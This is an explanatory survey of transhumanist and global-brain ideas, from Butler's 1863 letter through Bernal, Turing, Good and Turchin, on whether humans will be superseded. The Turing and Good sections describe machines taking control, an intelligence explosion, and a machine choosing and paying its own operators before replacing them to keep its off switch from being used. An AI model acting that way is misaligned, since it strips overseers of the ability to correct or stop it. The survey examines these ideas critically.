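# The global brain and the posthuman future in transhumanist thought: superintelligence and the claim that humans will become obsolete

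## What is being claimed about humans, networks and machines

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. Transhumanists are interested in anti-ageing medicine, genetic engineering, brain implants and machine intelligence, and many expect these to lead to beings far more capable than any person alive today. Another idea, with a partly separate history, is that humanity and its communication networks are growing together into a single planetary intelligence. Since the nineteenth century, writers have predicted one or both of these outcomes. The phrase "posthuman future" can cover nearly all of their predictions, though these differ widely in what they would mean for ordinary people.

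### The terms

Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, a set of questions and answers that transhumanists began in 1998 and have revised several times, is the closest thing the movement has to an agreed text. Humanity+, a membership organisation, uses the word *posthuman* for possible future beings whose basic capacities exceed ours so radically that they no longer clearly count as human. A posthuman could be an entirely synthetic AI, an improved upload (a person's mind copied or transferred from the brain to a computer), or a biological person changed by the cumulative effect of many smaller alterations. The term covers both our descendants and things we only built, which causes much of the confusion about it.

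According to EBSCO's reference article on the posthuman, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the association that became Humanity+, names three basic capacities: healthspan, cognition and emotion. Superhuman performance in any one of them is enough to make someone posthuman, so a person who stayed vigorous for five centuries with an ordinary mind would qualify.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks about as well as people can. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, whether it consists of one program, many programs or a network. Someone who predicts AGI is therefore not necessarily predicting superintelligence.

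Humanity+ divides superintelligence into a weak and a strong form. The weak form is a human intellect running on faster hardware. At a thousand times the speed of a brain, it would have a thousand times as many thoughts in a day, but of a familiar kind. The strong form would also be qualitatively smarter, as a human is compared with a dog. Speeding up a dog's brain, by any amount, would not produce a human intellect. Humanity+ concedes that the line between the two forms is blurry, because a person who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can.

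The global brain is the network of all people and their information technology, seen as one distributed system that learns, decides and solves problems. The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen explains the idea in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000) and says that no person, organisation or computer controls the system. He connects it with the superorganism, a group of organisms, such as an ant colony, so interdependent that one can treat it as a single organism. In his version, the information network is society's nervous system, and mining, industry, transport and waste disposal make up its metabolism.

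It is unclear how literally to take the idea of a global brain. In Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, the term is a "metaphor" for the network of people and their technologies. His introduction to a journal issue, *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (2017), treats the network as a nervous system for the social superorganism. In the FAQ, he accepts that the global brain can have emotions, which he defines as strong reactions to events that help or hinder a system's goals. His example is the grief that spread through millions of people after the death of Princess Diana. But each of those people grieved individually, and the example gives no reason to think that the network grieved as well.

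A less exotic reading requires only that the network perform well, which raises the question of what to compare it with. Outperforming a single person is a low bar, since most scientific disciplines and many firms do so. Bostrom set a much higher bar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform any existing collective or other cognitive system across many very general domains.

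### Transhumanism and the other posthumanism

Academics in the humanities usually use "posthumanism" in a different sense from transhumanists. *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the word. It can be read as "posthuman-ism", a discourse about whatever comes after humans, or as "post-humanism", a discourse that comes after humanism, the tradition that puts the human being at the centre of knowledge and value. Transhumanists fit the first reading, while the academic critics mostly fit the second.

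The philosopher Francesca Ferrando (2013) criticizes transhumanism in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*. She writes that posthumanism and transhumanism both took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that both regard the human as changeable. But transhumanists inherit the Enlightenment's trust in reason and progress and carry it further, making their position an "ultra-humanism". She objects that they propose to improve "the human" without asking who has been counted as human. Western thought, she argues, ranked humans above everything else and also ranked people against each other, leaving women, enslaved people, gays and lesbians, and disabled people at the margins of the category.

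A critical posthumanist can therefore reject human primacy without wanting machines to take humans' place at the top. Ferrando says the primacy of humans should not give way to the primacy of anything else, including machines. She will discuss migration into space but not its "colonization", a word she often finds in transhumanist writing.

Humanity+ returns the criticism, complaining that some authors write as though a change in how we see ourselves could make us posthuman. It calls this a corruption of the term's original meaning and says that only radical technological changes to our brains and bodies could make us posthuman. The complaint is fair in substance, because rethinking humanism will not make anyone live to 500. The appeal to an original meaning is weaker, because Ferrando finds both "posthuman" and "posthumanism" in a 1977 essay by the literary critic Ihab Hassan, thirteen years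 before the philosopher Max More gave transhumanism its modern definition.

A third usage comes from the philosopher David Roden, whose book *Posthuman Life* clarifies the terms. A commentator on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) traces most of the confusion in this field to the word "posthumanism" and its overlap with "transhumanism". Roden's position is "speculative posthumanism". According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, transhumanists make the ethical claim that enhancing humanity would be good, whereas Roden makes only the metaphysical claim that posthumans could exist.

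### Four claims

Roden's distinction between what could happen and what would be good is one of several that writers on these subjects tend to lose. Four claims are in play:

- **The network claim:** the network of people and computers is becoming an intelligent whole.
- **The capability claim:** programs will exceed human ability in general.
- **The supersession claim:** humans will lose their place to something else.
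- **The approval claim:** this would be good.

It is easy to slide from each to the next, and in every case somebody has declined to.

In his FAQ for Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen accepts the network claim but argues against the capability claim. He wrote in 2000 that AI researchers want to build an independently intelligent system, whereas global brain researchers want to amplify the intelligence that people and groups already have. He argued that something plus a brain will always be greater than the something alone, so people equipped with machines should stay ahead of machines alone. This holds only if the human partner never slows the pair down or spoils its work. He supports the argument by analogy with evolution, which tends to keep tested parts and build on them.

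Humanity+ accepts the capability claim but largely not the supersession claim. It expects that biological humans will stop being the smartest life form, and it wants the builders of a superintelligence to make friendliness to humans its top goal. But it also says that superintelligence may be the last invention humans need to make, since the machines could do all later science and engineering better. This comes close to the supersession claim because it would make at least human researchers and engineers obsolete.

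People can take the prospect of humans being superseded seriously without approving of it. Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who wrote the 2000 *Wired* article "Why the future doesn't need us", took the danger seriously and concluded that research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology should stop. Roden would withhold judgment altogether. According to The Kurzweil Library's *How Human Will Posthumans Be?*, nobody now can anticipate how posthumans will assess the world.

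People can also approve of becoming posthuman without predicting that it will happen. Humanity+ tells readers who want to become posthuman that there is currently no way to do it and no guarantee of success later. Humans could be superseded even without programs that exceed them in general ability. Genetically altered people might push unaltered people aside without any AI, and many narrow programs might together take over most paid work.

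### What supersession could mean

Humans could be superseded economically, if nobody needs their work any more; politically, if they no longer decide what happens; or biologically, if they no longer exist. Biological supersession brings the other two with it, but economic and political supersession can each happen without the other. Even if machines did all the work, citizens might own them, live on the proceeds and vote on how to use them. Or people might keep their jobs while systems they can neither understand nor overrule decide every important question.

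Political supersession also comes in degrees, as in the network Heylighen describes, which he means to be benign. He writes that the intelligent web only gives advice, which anyone may refuse. But the advice will draw on much more experience than a single user has, so he expects users to follow it gladly in most cases. The full reasons will be too long for one brain to take in, so he expects the system to supply a simplified version. People can keep the right to refuse long after they have stopped using it. The term "gradual disempowerment" describes people losing influence as they are replaced step by step in the economy, culture and government, without a sudden takeover.

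Roden (2018), *Disconnection at the Limit*, defines posthumans by their independence and not by their ability. They are agents that technology has separated from human social systems. A robot remains a "wide human", part of the human world in an extended sense, as long as its existence depends on the functions it performs for people. A brilliant AI that would cease to exist if its customers stopped paying is therefore still a wide human, while a colony of fairly unintelligent machines that could repair, power and copy themselves would be posthuman. The usual definition, based on capacity, would classify only the AI as posthuman.

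How humans would become obsolete matters as much as what "obsolete" means. People might themselves turn into posthumans (transformation), or something else might take over without them continuing as part of it (replacement). Humanity+ approves of transformation and explicitly rejects replacement. It says that people are not disposable and that it would be wrong to let those now living die needlessly to make room for "better" ones. It wants everyone to have the option of becoming posthuman. Because people could decline, Humanity+ insists that the word "posthuman" doesn't imply a world without humans.

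Whether a change counts as transformation can depend on the unsettled philosophical problem of personal identity. Humanity+ reports a widely held view that a person survives if their memories, values and dispositions carry over and their earlier states help to cause the later ones. On that view, uploading someone through a scan that destroys the brain transforms them. If the view is wrong, the person dies and a good likeness replaces them. Copies complicate the view, because two uploads of the same brain would both meet its conditions but would not be the same individual.

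### Three imagined futures

Heylighen describes a future in which people live inside a planetary network. Humans survive as a species and remain necessary, because the network draws its intelligence from the variety of its members and would cease to exist if they stopped using it. They would lose only their rank as the most intelligent system on Earth, to the network they are part of. Heylighen calls this step a metasystem transition, in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control, as when cells formed animals. He expects the network to tolerate individuals or small groups who stay out, provided they do no harm, but he also thinks the advantages of joining will force most groups to imitate those who have joined.

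If uploads are the same people as the humans they came from, uploading is the clearest case of humans being transformed rather than replaced. If everyone uploaded, *Homo sapiens* would be gone as a biological species without anyone having died. Humanity+ notes that uploads could think a thousand times faster than we do, live without physical food or housing, and copy themselves so quickly that resources would run short without regulation. People who did not upload might then be replaced economically, since it is hard to see what work they could sell. The upload future also overlaps with the network one. Heylighen imagines a software agent that has learned its user's way of thinking so well that it carries on in the network after the user's death, as a kind of "ghost".

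In the remaining future, independent AI exists and humans do not, so humans have been replaced economically, politically and biologically. Humanity+ counts this danger among its existential risks, which it defines as events that would extinguish intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential. Read strictly, that definition does not cover a future in which people die out and capable machines flourish, because intelligent life of a sort would continue. Humanity+ even uses the word "posthuman" in a way that includes synthetic AIs. A separate principle, that people are not disposable, rules out such a world. Someone who kept the definition but dropped the principle would be close to successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, inherit the world from humanity.

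## Machine successors and the world brain before the Internet, 1863 to 1965

### Butler's mechanical kingdom

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that applied Darwin's theory to machinery. The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who spent four years in the colony and had got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he had published an anonymous dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of Darwin in the same newspaper in late 1862.

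Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of nature, after the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms, and traces them all back to the lever. He says the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, much as small modern vertebrates descend from larger ancestors, and that some machines still have useless parts left over from an older form. Plants and animals evolve by natural selection, but machines evolve because people keep and copy the ones that are useful to them. Each improvement makes machines stronger and better at regulating themselves, and Butler expects this self-regulation to be to them what intellect has been to us. He concludes that we are making our own successors, and that humans will one day be to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans.

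Butler thinks humans might live well under the rule of machines. The machines would need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young, so they would have reason to be kind, and a domesticated human would probably live better than a wild one. Humans would lose power without dying out, but this arrangement would last only as long as machines could not reproduce by themselves. Butler jokes about a fertile union between two steam engines, but he also points out that machines were already helping to make machines.

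Butler's argument has a gap, because if people select machines for their usefulness, the machines should become obedient, as dogs have through breeding. He answers that people are becoming dependent on machines. Every day more people spend their lives tending them, and nobody can stop. He calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. That inference is too quick, since people cannot give up farming either, and it would be odd to conclude that wheat governs them. Still, machines don't need to be clever or malicious for people to depend on them in this way, and this part of the letter relies least on biology. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant any of it, since he ends by presenting the subject "gratis" to the local Philosophical Society. But he later turned the letter into the "Book of the Machines" in his 1872 novel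 *Erewhon*, as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

### Society as organism, library and mind

Butler's letter describes a population of machines, and nothing in it joins them into one mind. The idea of a single collective mind came from people thinking about society. Heylighen divides the idea's history into three strands, according to whether writers pictured a social organism, a universal store of knowledge or a higher level of consciousness.

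The philosopher Herbert Spencer, the main figure in the first strand, based his *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896) on the postulate that society is an organism. He argued that a society, like an animal, becomes more complex as it grows, that its parts become more interdependent, and that it far outlives its individual units. But he did not extend the comparison to the mind. In the higher animals, one part of the body specialises in feeling and thought while the rest becomes insensitive. He thought this could not happen in a society because its members are physically separate, so consciousness stays spread through all of them.

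Heylighen argues that Spencer found no brain-like structure in society because he had no concept of a global information network. This does not quite answer Spencer, who denied that a society feels anything as a whole. A network carries signals between people, but only the people feel, however fast the signals travel. Spencer's denial still allows for a society that remembers, decides or solves problems as a whole.

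The comparison of society to an organism later fell out of favour among sociologists, partly because it served those in power. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa had used it to tell rebellious plebeians that the hands should not revolt against the other organs. Marxists objected that it hid conflict, and free-market economists objected that it reduced individuals to cells.

The second strand began with the practical problem that, by the end of the nineteenth century, there was too much knowledge for any encyclopedia to hold. Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of what is now information science, designed a system of texts and images connected by links. In 1935 he imagined machinery that would register everything in the universe, and everything people did, as it happened. Anyone could then sit in an armchair and call up a magnified passage on their own screen. Otlet considered even this second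 best, writing that a man absorbed into an omniscient being would not need documentation at all.

The novelist H. G. Wells published a similar plan in 1938, called "World Brain". He wanted a permanent world encyclopedia, with a large staff constantly indexing human knowledge, and saw no practical obstacle to it. Neither he nor Otlet had a clear idea of the technology beyond filing systems, microfilm and the telephone. The American engineer Vannevar Bush came closer in 1945 with his "memex", a device for storing documents and the links between them, but Heylighen observes that it extended one person's memory rather than pooling everyone's.

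Wells expected his index to give humanity a common understanding and a common purpose, and so lead to world peace. The index could plausibly create a common understanding, but a common purpose does not follow, because two governments can read the same figures about an oil field and both want the oil. Wells's world brain is a memory, so something else has to choose goals and make decisions. Heylighen makes a similar point about Wikipedia, which he regards as approaching the ideal of Otlet and Wells but still far from an active, autonomous global brain.

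The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin went much further. The Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955. They rest on what he called the law of complexity and consciousness, which holds that living things become more complex and more conscious together as evolution proceeds, as shown by the growing number of connections between their parts. He ranked the human brain, with its billions of neurons, highest so far. He thought the next stage was the noosphere, the worldwide network of thought, information and communication that grows on top of the biosphere. As this network became more closely connected, Teilhard expected a "sort of super-consciousness" in which the whole Earth forms a single thinking envelope and people achieve spiritual union.

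Even if the law holds for animals, Teilhard can extend it to humanity only by assuming that a link between two brains counts in the same way as a link inside one, which Spencer had denied. The law also does not explain how a new level of mind would form. Heylighen, who is sympathetic, calls this the fundamental question that the whole strand leaves unanswered. Later writers took it up, including Peter Russell, who coined the phrase "global brain", and the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin.

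The British biologist Peter Medawar, who had shared a Nobel Prize the year before, reviewed the English translation of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man* in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1961. He judged most of it to be nonsense and wrote that Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because he had taken such pains to deceive himself first. His most useful complaint is that Teilhard takes words like "energy", "force" and "dimension" from physics and uses them as metaphors, but then reasons as though they kept their scientific meaning. Teilhard calls consciousness a form of energy in one place and a dimension in another. If Medawar is right, the law that consciousness rises with complexity cannot be tested, because nobody can say what quantity is supposed to rise. The noosphere can still be read as an early and rather good description of how closely communication was tying people together,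 but that description does not imply a super-consciousness.

### Bernal's linked brains and divided humanity

J. D. Bernal, a young Cambridge scientist, had already proposed a physical mechanism for joining minds in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He organized his forecast under the three traditional enemies of the soul. The world stands for inanimate nature, the flesh for the human body, and the devil for our own desires and confusions. Bernal predicted progress in each field as if the other two stood still, then combined the results. He granted that a single unforeseen discovery might change the whole course of development. A newspaper notice of the time, *The Man of the Future* (Papers Past), fairly called the essay "briskly dogmatic".

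Bernal begins with an ape that picks up a stone and so adds something foreign to its body. Clothes and spectacles are more lasting additions, but he considers the decisive step to be putting the apparatus inside the body. He says that a civilised worker's limbs are parasites that take nine-tenths of the energy in food. The first patient he imagines is an eminent physiologist who has broken his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive with fresh blood, as experimenters had already done with a dog's, and attach its nerves to instruments and motors.

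In Bernal's account, this transformation eventually becomes the normal end of youth. People spend 60 to 120 years in a "larval" state, free for dancing, poetry and love-making, and then undergo a long and rather unpleasant operation. It leaves the brain in a short rigid cylinder, bathed in fluid and supplied by an artificial heart and lungs. The new body has limbs arranged like a crustacean's and may have senses for infrared, X-rays and radio. Bernal asks the reader to take the details as a fable.

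Bernal reasons that if surgeons can connect a nerve to an electrical device, they can also connect it to a cell in another person's brain, by wire or by radio. At first such links would serve people who were thinking together on a common task. Gradually they would become permanent, until two or more brains functioned as one organism. Each brain would keep some individuality, because its internal connections would remain denser than those between brains. A single brain in a cylinder might last 300 years, or perhaps a thousand, but a compound mind could continue indefinitely, since new members would replace old ones whose memories the group already shared. Members would share feelings directly and divide the labour, with some minds looking after the functioning of others, and they might not all have equal rank.

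Bernal's linked brains would form the integrated nervous system that Spencer said society lacked. It is unclear whether they would work as described, because a wire between two brain cells carries a signal, which is not yet a thought. Two people who remember the same street do not store it in matching cells, so something would have to translate between the two brains, and Bernal does not say what.

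Bernal is more careful about the psychology. He writes that a compound mind would impair the existence of the ego for the first time, and that some balance would have to emerge between the personality of each member and that of the whole. He thinks people will probably take the physiological steps before anyone knows their mental effects, which might wreck the whole organism. He also leaves open whether the compounds would keep merging until only one intelligence remained, or would multiply and come into conflict, though he leans towards the second because of the distances in space.

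Popowich (2021) argues in *Compound Brain or General Intellect?* that Bernal's compound brain is meant to overcome the isolation of the individual but carries the liberal idea of a self-contained individual into the future. Bernal's text supports this only in part, since he promises that individual identity will survive but also that the ego will not survive intact. Another later critic, who signs as CRS, calls the argument for mechanised bodies "balderdash". CRS argues that an ordinary person could operate the same instruments from outside, and that a brain moved into a box is still the same brain. In CRS's view it would probably think worse, because brain and body evolved together, and fever shows that the body affects thought. CRS adds that if tools are already part of the human species, the tools can evolve instead of the body.

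Bernal anticipated part of this objection. He conceded that a transformed man might at first perform less well than a healthy one, but replied that the transformed man would still be better off than a dead one. That reply works for the physiologist with the broken neck, but it gives a healthy person no reason to be transformed. The critic's point about the unchanged brain does not apply to the compound mind, because the gain would come from the links between brains.

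Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about even odds but did not explain the figure. He doubted that everyone would take part, because evolution seldom transforms a whole stock, just as most fish never left the sea. He argued that earlier aristocracies fell, or their advantages spread to everyone else, because they differed only superficially from other people. A caste that rebuilt its own bodies would differ in substance and keep moving ahead. He guessed that scientists, technicians and those who thought like them might make up a tenth of the population. They would govern by giving advice and use psychology to keep the majority docile "under the appearance of perfect freedom". He thought that if the majority ever noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to act.

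Bernal also gave three reasons why the split might not occur. Laboratories need more and more outside workers. Talent can turn up in any child, so science has to recruit widely and depends on general education. Scientists are also emotionally conservative and would be shocked at the suggestion that they were abandoning mankind. Bernal thought these obstacles would weaken as scientific institutions acquired their own funds and the public learned to value science above morals or politics. He expected this to happen more easily in a future Soviet state than under capitalism.

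If the split came, there might not be room for both kinds. The altered beings would then be "obliged in self-defense" to reduce the numbers of the others. Or they might move into space and leave the Earth to the old humanity as a zoo, so well managed that its inhabitants would not know they were in one. This resembles Butler's picture of humans as domestic animals, except that the keepers used to be human. Some people would be transformed, and in the same event they would replace the rest. Bernal saw that the description depends on who is speaking. One can say that a new species has left humanity behind, or that humanity, "the humanity that counts", has changed and left some stragglers. The second description makes the stragglers' fate sound unimportant.

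The novelist Olaf Stapledon soon imagined a harsher version. In his fictional history of humanity, as retold in Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild*, enormous brains in towers 40 feet across enslave the earlier humans who still have ordinary bodies.

All the intelligence in Bernal's book descends from human brains, though synthetic parts gradually replace the cells until the original human line survives only as a curiosity, if at all. No machine in the book thinks for itself. In a foreword written in November 1968, Bernal named the electronic computer as one of the triumphs he had not foreseen, but he mentioned only its use in guidance and communications. He still considered the chapter on the devil the most important, and thought the closing chapters, where he combined his predictions, needed the most alteration.

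Julian Huxley, a British biologist and the first head of UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism" with a 1957 essay of that title. Two years later he introduced Teilhard's book to English readers. Huxley wrote that only scattered individuals had transcended themselves so far, but that the whole human species could do so if it wished. He defined transhumanism as "man remaining man" while realising new possibilities of his nature. He wanted to achieve this through knowledge and better social conditions, without surgery or linked brains. Yet he also expected an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a fossil human who lived hundreds of thousands of years ago. This is hard to reconcile with "man remaining man", because a change on that scale would make our descendants posthuman by most definitions.

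### Turing and Good

The thinking machine, missing from Bernal, arrived with the first computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk given on a BBC radio programme made in Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) expected that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*, but did not say when or how fast. In another warning from the same year, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing added that even if people stayed in charge, say by cutting the electricity at crucial moments, humanity would still "feel greatly humbled".

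Machines that do not die and can converse would be good learners, but this does not explain why each machine should build a better one. The mathematician John von Neumann had disputed the common intuition that a maker ought to be more complicated than the thing it makes, in passages from 1948 and 1949 that Muehlhauser (2012) collects in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He held that automata below a certain level of complexity can only produce automata simpler than themselves, but that those above it can produce more complex ones, in a process that can become "explosive".

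I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, turned this into an argument. The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, with one that he left unstated, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
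2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on (unstated).
5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

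People often leave out the condition that the machine be docile, as the film-maker James Barrat complains in "Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent", an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*.

The third step is sound in most cases. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a far better designer should be able to improve on their work, unless they had already reached a limit. But the conclusion that human intelligence is left far behind does not depend on the explosion, because Good defines the machine as far more intelligent than any person. The harder step is getting to such a machine from one that is only as good as a person.

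Good replied to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when the usual method of making human brains was easier. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build such a machine at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He explained his reasons more clearly in an earlier chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He wrote that the main difficulty was to reach the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching a baby's would then cost many times more, but reaching a baby Newton's would add only a small percentage to that. He suggested that human brains may have stopped growing for reasons unrelated to thought, such as the weight of a head that a body can carry upright. Machines don't have that constraint. This is a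 decent reason to doubt that human ability is a natural ceiling, though it does not establish what the next stage would cost.

Good also assumes, without saying so, that improvement continues. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 percent of the original machine's ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but the total gain never exceeds 20 percent. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each gain is *r* times the last, the gains add up to *g*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1, and grow without limit when *r* is 1 or more. Good's argument needs the second case, or at least an *r* close to 1, and he gives no reason to expect it. Even if ability rises without limit, it might take centuries to increase much if every redesign takes twice as long as the last. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who starts from Good's paragraph, treats the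 growth rate of reinvested intelligence as an open problem, and the philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with an explicit premise about the size of the gains.

Good had raised several of these doubts himself in 1962. Machines might have a ceiling, in which case the hope of an explosion in science would rest on specially bred human geniuses, though he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. A selfish machine might also refuse to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger, but in a note to the same chapter he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would run into insoluble problems of organisation. According to an editor's note at the end, some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. The argument is therefore strong on whether machine designers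 could overtake human ones, but much weaker on how far or how fast they would then go.

I. J. Good's predicted dates were too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century.

Good began the 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat reports that Good later reversed this, citing a short autobiography that Good wrote in the third person and submitted in 1998 when he received an award as a computer pioneer. Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, after Good's death. In the words Barrat quotes, Good "now suspects" that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought international competition meant that we could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

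The report looks sound, since it rests on Good's own words and Pendleton independently remembered that Good had changed his mind. But "suspects" is weaker than "expects", and the reversal was less sudden than Barrat suggests. In 1959, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. By 1970 he no longer trusted the off switch that Turing had mentioned. He thought a machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He gave a world without people a value of zero if its machines were not conscious, and ranked it above societies where most people had lived in misery.

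Good's view of rivalry between states changed most. In 1962 he imagined one great machine in America and another in Russia, which would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government. By 1998 he thought the same competition would keep anyone from stopping.

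## How a planetary network was supposed to become intelligent, 1977 to 2002

### Turchin's levels of control

Good had imagined an American and a Russian machine connecting themselves into one. Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, similarly expected people to connect their nervous systems. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), he tried to explain how a new level of organisation comes into being, which Teilhard had left unexplained. The title is a tribute to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*.

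Turchin's answer was the metasystem transition. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, which he wrote with the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, defines a metasystem as a larger system S′ that unites copies of any system S, possibly with variations, and adds a mechanism that controls their behaviour and production. Creating S′ is a metasystem transition. Its highest activity is always control of what was previously the highest activity. An army is a metasystem of conscripts. The four arithmetic operations are the highest activity in a mechanical calculator, but in a modern computer a program controls them, and with the programming language Fortran a translator produces the program.

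Turchin and Joslyn apply the same formula to evolution. Movement is control of position, the simple reflex is control of movement, and the complex reflex is control of simple reflexes. Association, which lets an animal learn from experience, is control of complex reflexes. Human thinking is control of association, and culture is control of human thinking.

In his book, Turchin uses an example to explain the step from association to thinking. Suppose an animal is in situation A and wants to reach Z. It knows that A can lead to B, C or D, that B can lead to E or F, that D can lead to G, H, I or J, and that I can lead to B, C or Z. No single association takes it from A to Z, so it does nothing or flounders. A person tries combinations mentally, rejects A–B–E as useless, and eventually finds A–D–I–Z. The environment once determined the list of associations, but now the brain can work on the list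 by trial and error. Turchin concedes that apes can do a little of this, since they will stack cubes to reach food. He thinks our ancestors' ability crossed a threshold at which it became important for survival.

That explains one step clearly, but the steps may not all be of the same kind. The definition allows a transition with only one copy, so a heater with a thermostat would seem to qualify. A definition this broad lets one find metasystem transitions almost anywhere in the past but gives little guidance about what comes next. Control of culture might mean science, a world government or a censor. Turchin chose science, which he called the "super-brain" of the "super-being" that humanity forms as a whole. His evidence was that population, production and science were growing at rates in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 4. He compared this to an organism whose muscles grow faster than its body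 and whose brain grows faster than its muscles, but science can grow quickly without controlling anything.

Turchin also thought that some transitions make many more possible. A child at the foot of a giant stairway gains no height until they can climb one step, and then they can climb them all. *From Step to Step*, a chapter of the same book, applies this to toolmaking, in which people make a tool, then a tool for making that tool, and so on up to modern industry. Good's intelligence explosion follows the same pattern and has the same weakness, because the steps may get higher.

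Turchin had no doubt that nervous systems would one day exchange information directly, an idea Bernal had proposed in 1929, and he thought it might happen fairly soon. He added that a joined nerve network would need some higher system to control it. People might keep their present consciousness and experience the controller as something alien above them, or they might merge into a "single Supreme Soul". He considered the merger more probable and more attractive. He gave no real argument that it was more probable, but its appeal is clear, since a merged mind would not die when its members did.

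In 1977 Turchin promised immortality to the merged consciousness and saw no way for people now living to return in it. He wrote that people, like the apes they came from, are "not worth resurrection". A later manifesto on Principia Cybernetica Web instead describes linked nervous systems as a way for "an individual human person to achieve immortality". The two promises are hard to reconcile, because if the members have merged into one soul, it is unclear which individual has survived.

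Turchin wondered whether our descendants would want to be joined at all, and whether humans might be unsuitable material. He noted that ants have perfectly stable societies, but their brains are so small that uniting them produces no new kind of mind. Our species might be at a similar dead end. He advised preserving as many variations as possible, so that evolution could go back and take another path.

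### Ten billion neurons, ten billion people

Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, cared less about evolutionary mechanisms. In *The Global Brain* (1982) he compared society to an organism, using the systems scientist James Grier Miller's theory of the functions every living system must perform, such as processing resources, learning and making decisions. Russell later counted 18 of the 19 characteristics of living organisms in society, with only reproduction missing. He hoped that meditation and similar techniques would help people worldwide work together more closely.

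Russell also had an argument based on numbers, which Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995) applied to the Internet in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*. They argued that a complex system tends to undergo a phase transition, a sudden change of organisation like the freezing of water, when it has enough components and these communicate quickly and intensively enough. The brain was thought to have about 10 billion neurons, the Earth would soon have nearly 10 billion people, and the Internet could let those people communicate quickly enough. Mayer-Kress and Barczys therefore expected a global structure to organise itself, and thought people could use it to process information at a higher level and build new kinds of models.

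Heylighen calls this only a coarse analogy and adds that the neuron count is wrong, because the consensus had moved to 100 billion. The usual figure today is about 86 billion. About eight billion people are alive, which is still only about a tenth of that number.

The correction removes the coincidence between the two numbers, which was most of the argument's appeal. There could still be a threshold at some lower number, but nobody had derived one. Large numbers and constant communication are also not enough to produce a mind. A human liver has far more than 10 billion cells, which constantly exchange chemical signals, but it has no mind. Whether a collection of parts becomes a mind must depend on how they are connected and what they do with the signals, which the argument from numbers leaves out.

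Other writers used different comparisons. In *Metaman* (1993), the American biologist Gregory Stock gave that name to the superorganism that people and their machines were forming, and compared the growth of railways and communication networks with the growth of arteries and nerves. The French futurologist Joël de Rosnay called his version the "cybiont". He had earlier proposed a "macroscope", a way of looking at the flows of matter, energy and information through very large systems, much as a microscope shows very small ones. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) complains that such descriptions are mostly metaphors and do not analyse the mechanisms. The complaint is justified, because trees also have vessels that carry water and sugar, so a resemblance to arteries does not show that a network can become intelligent.

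### Free riders

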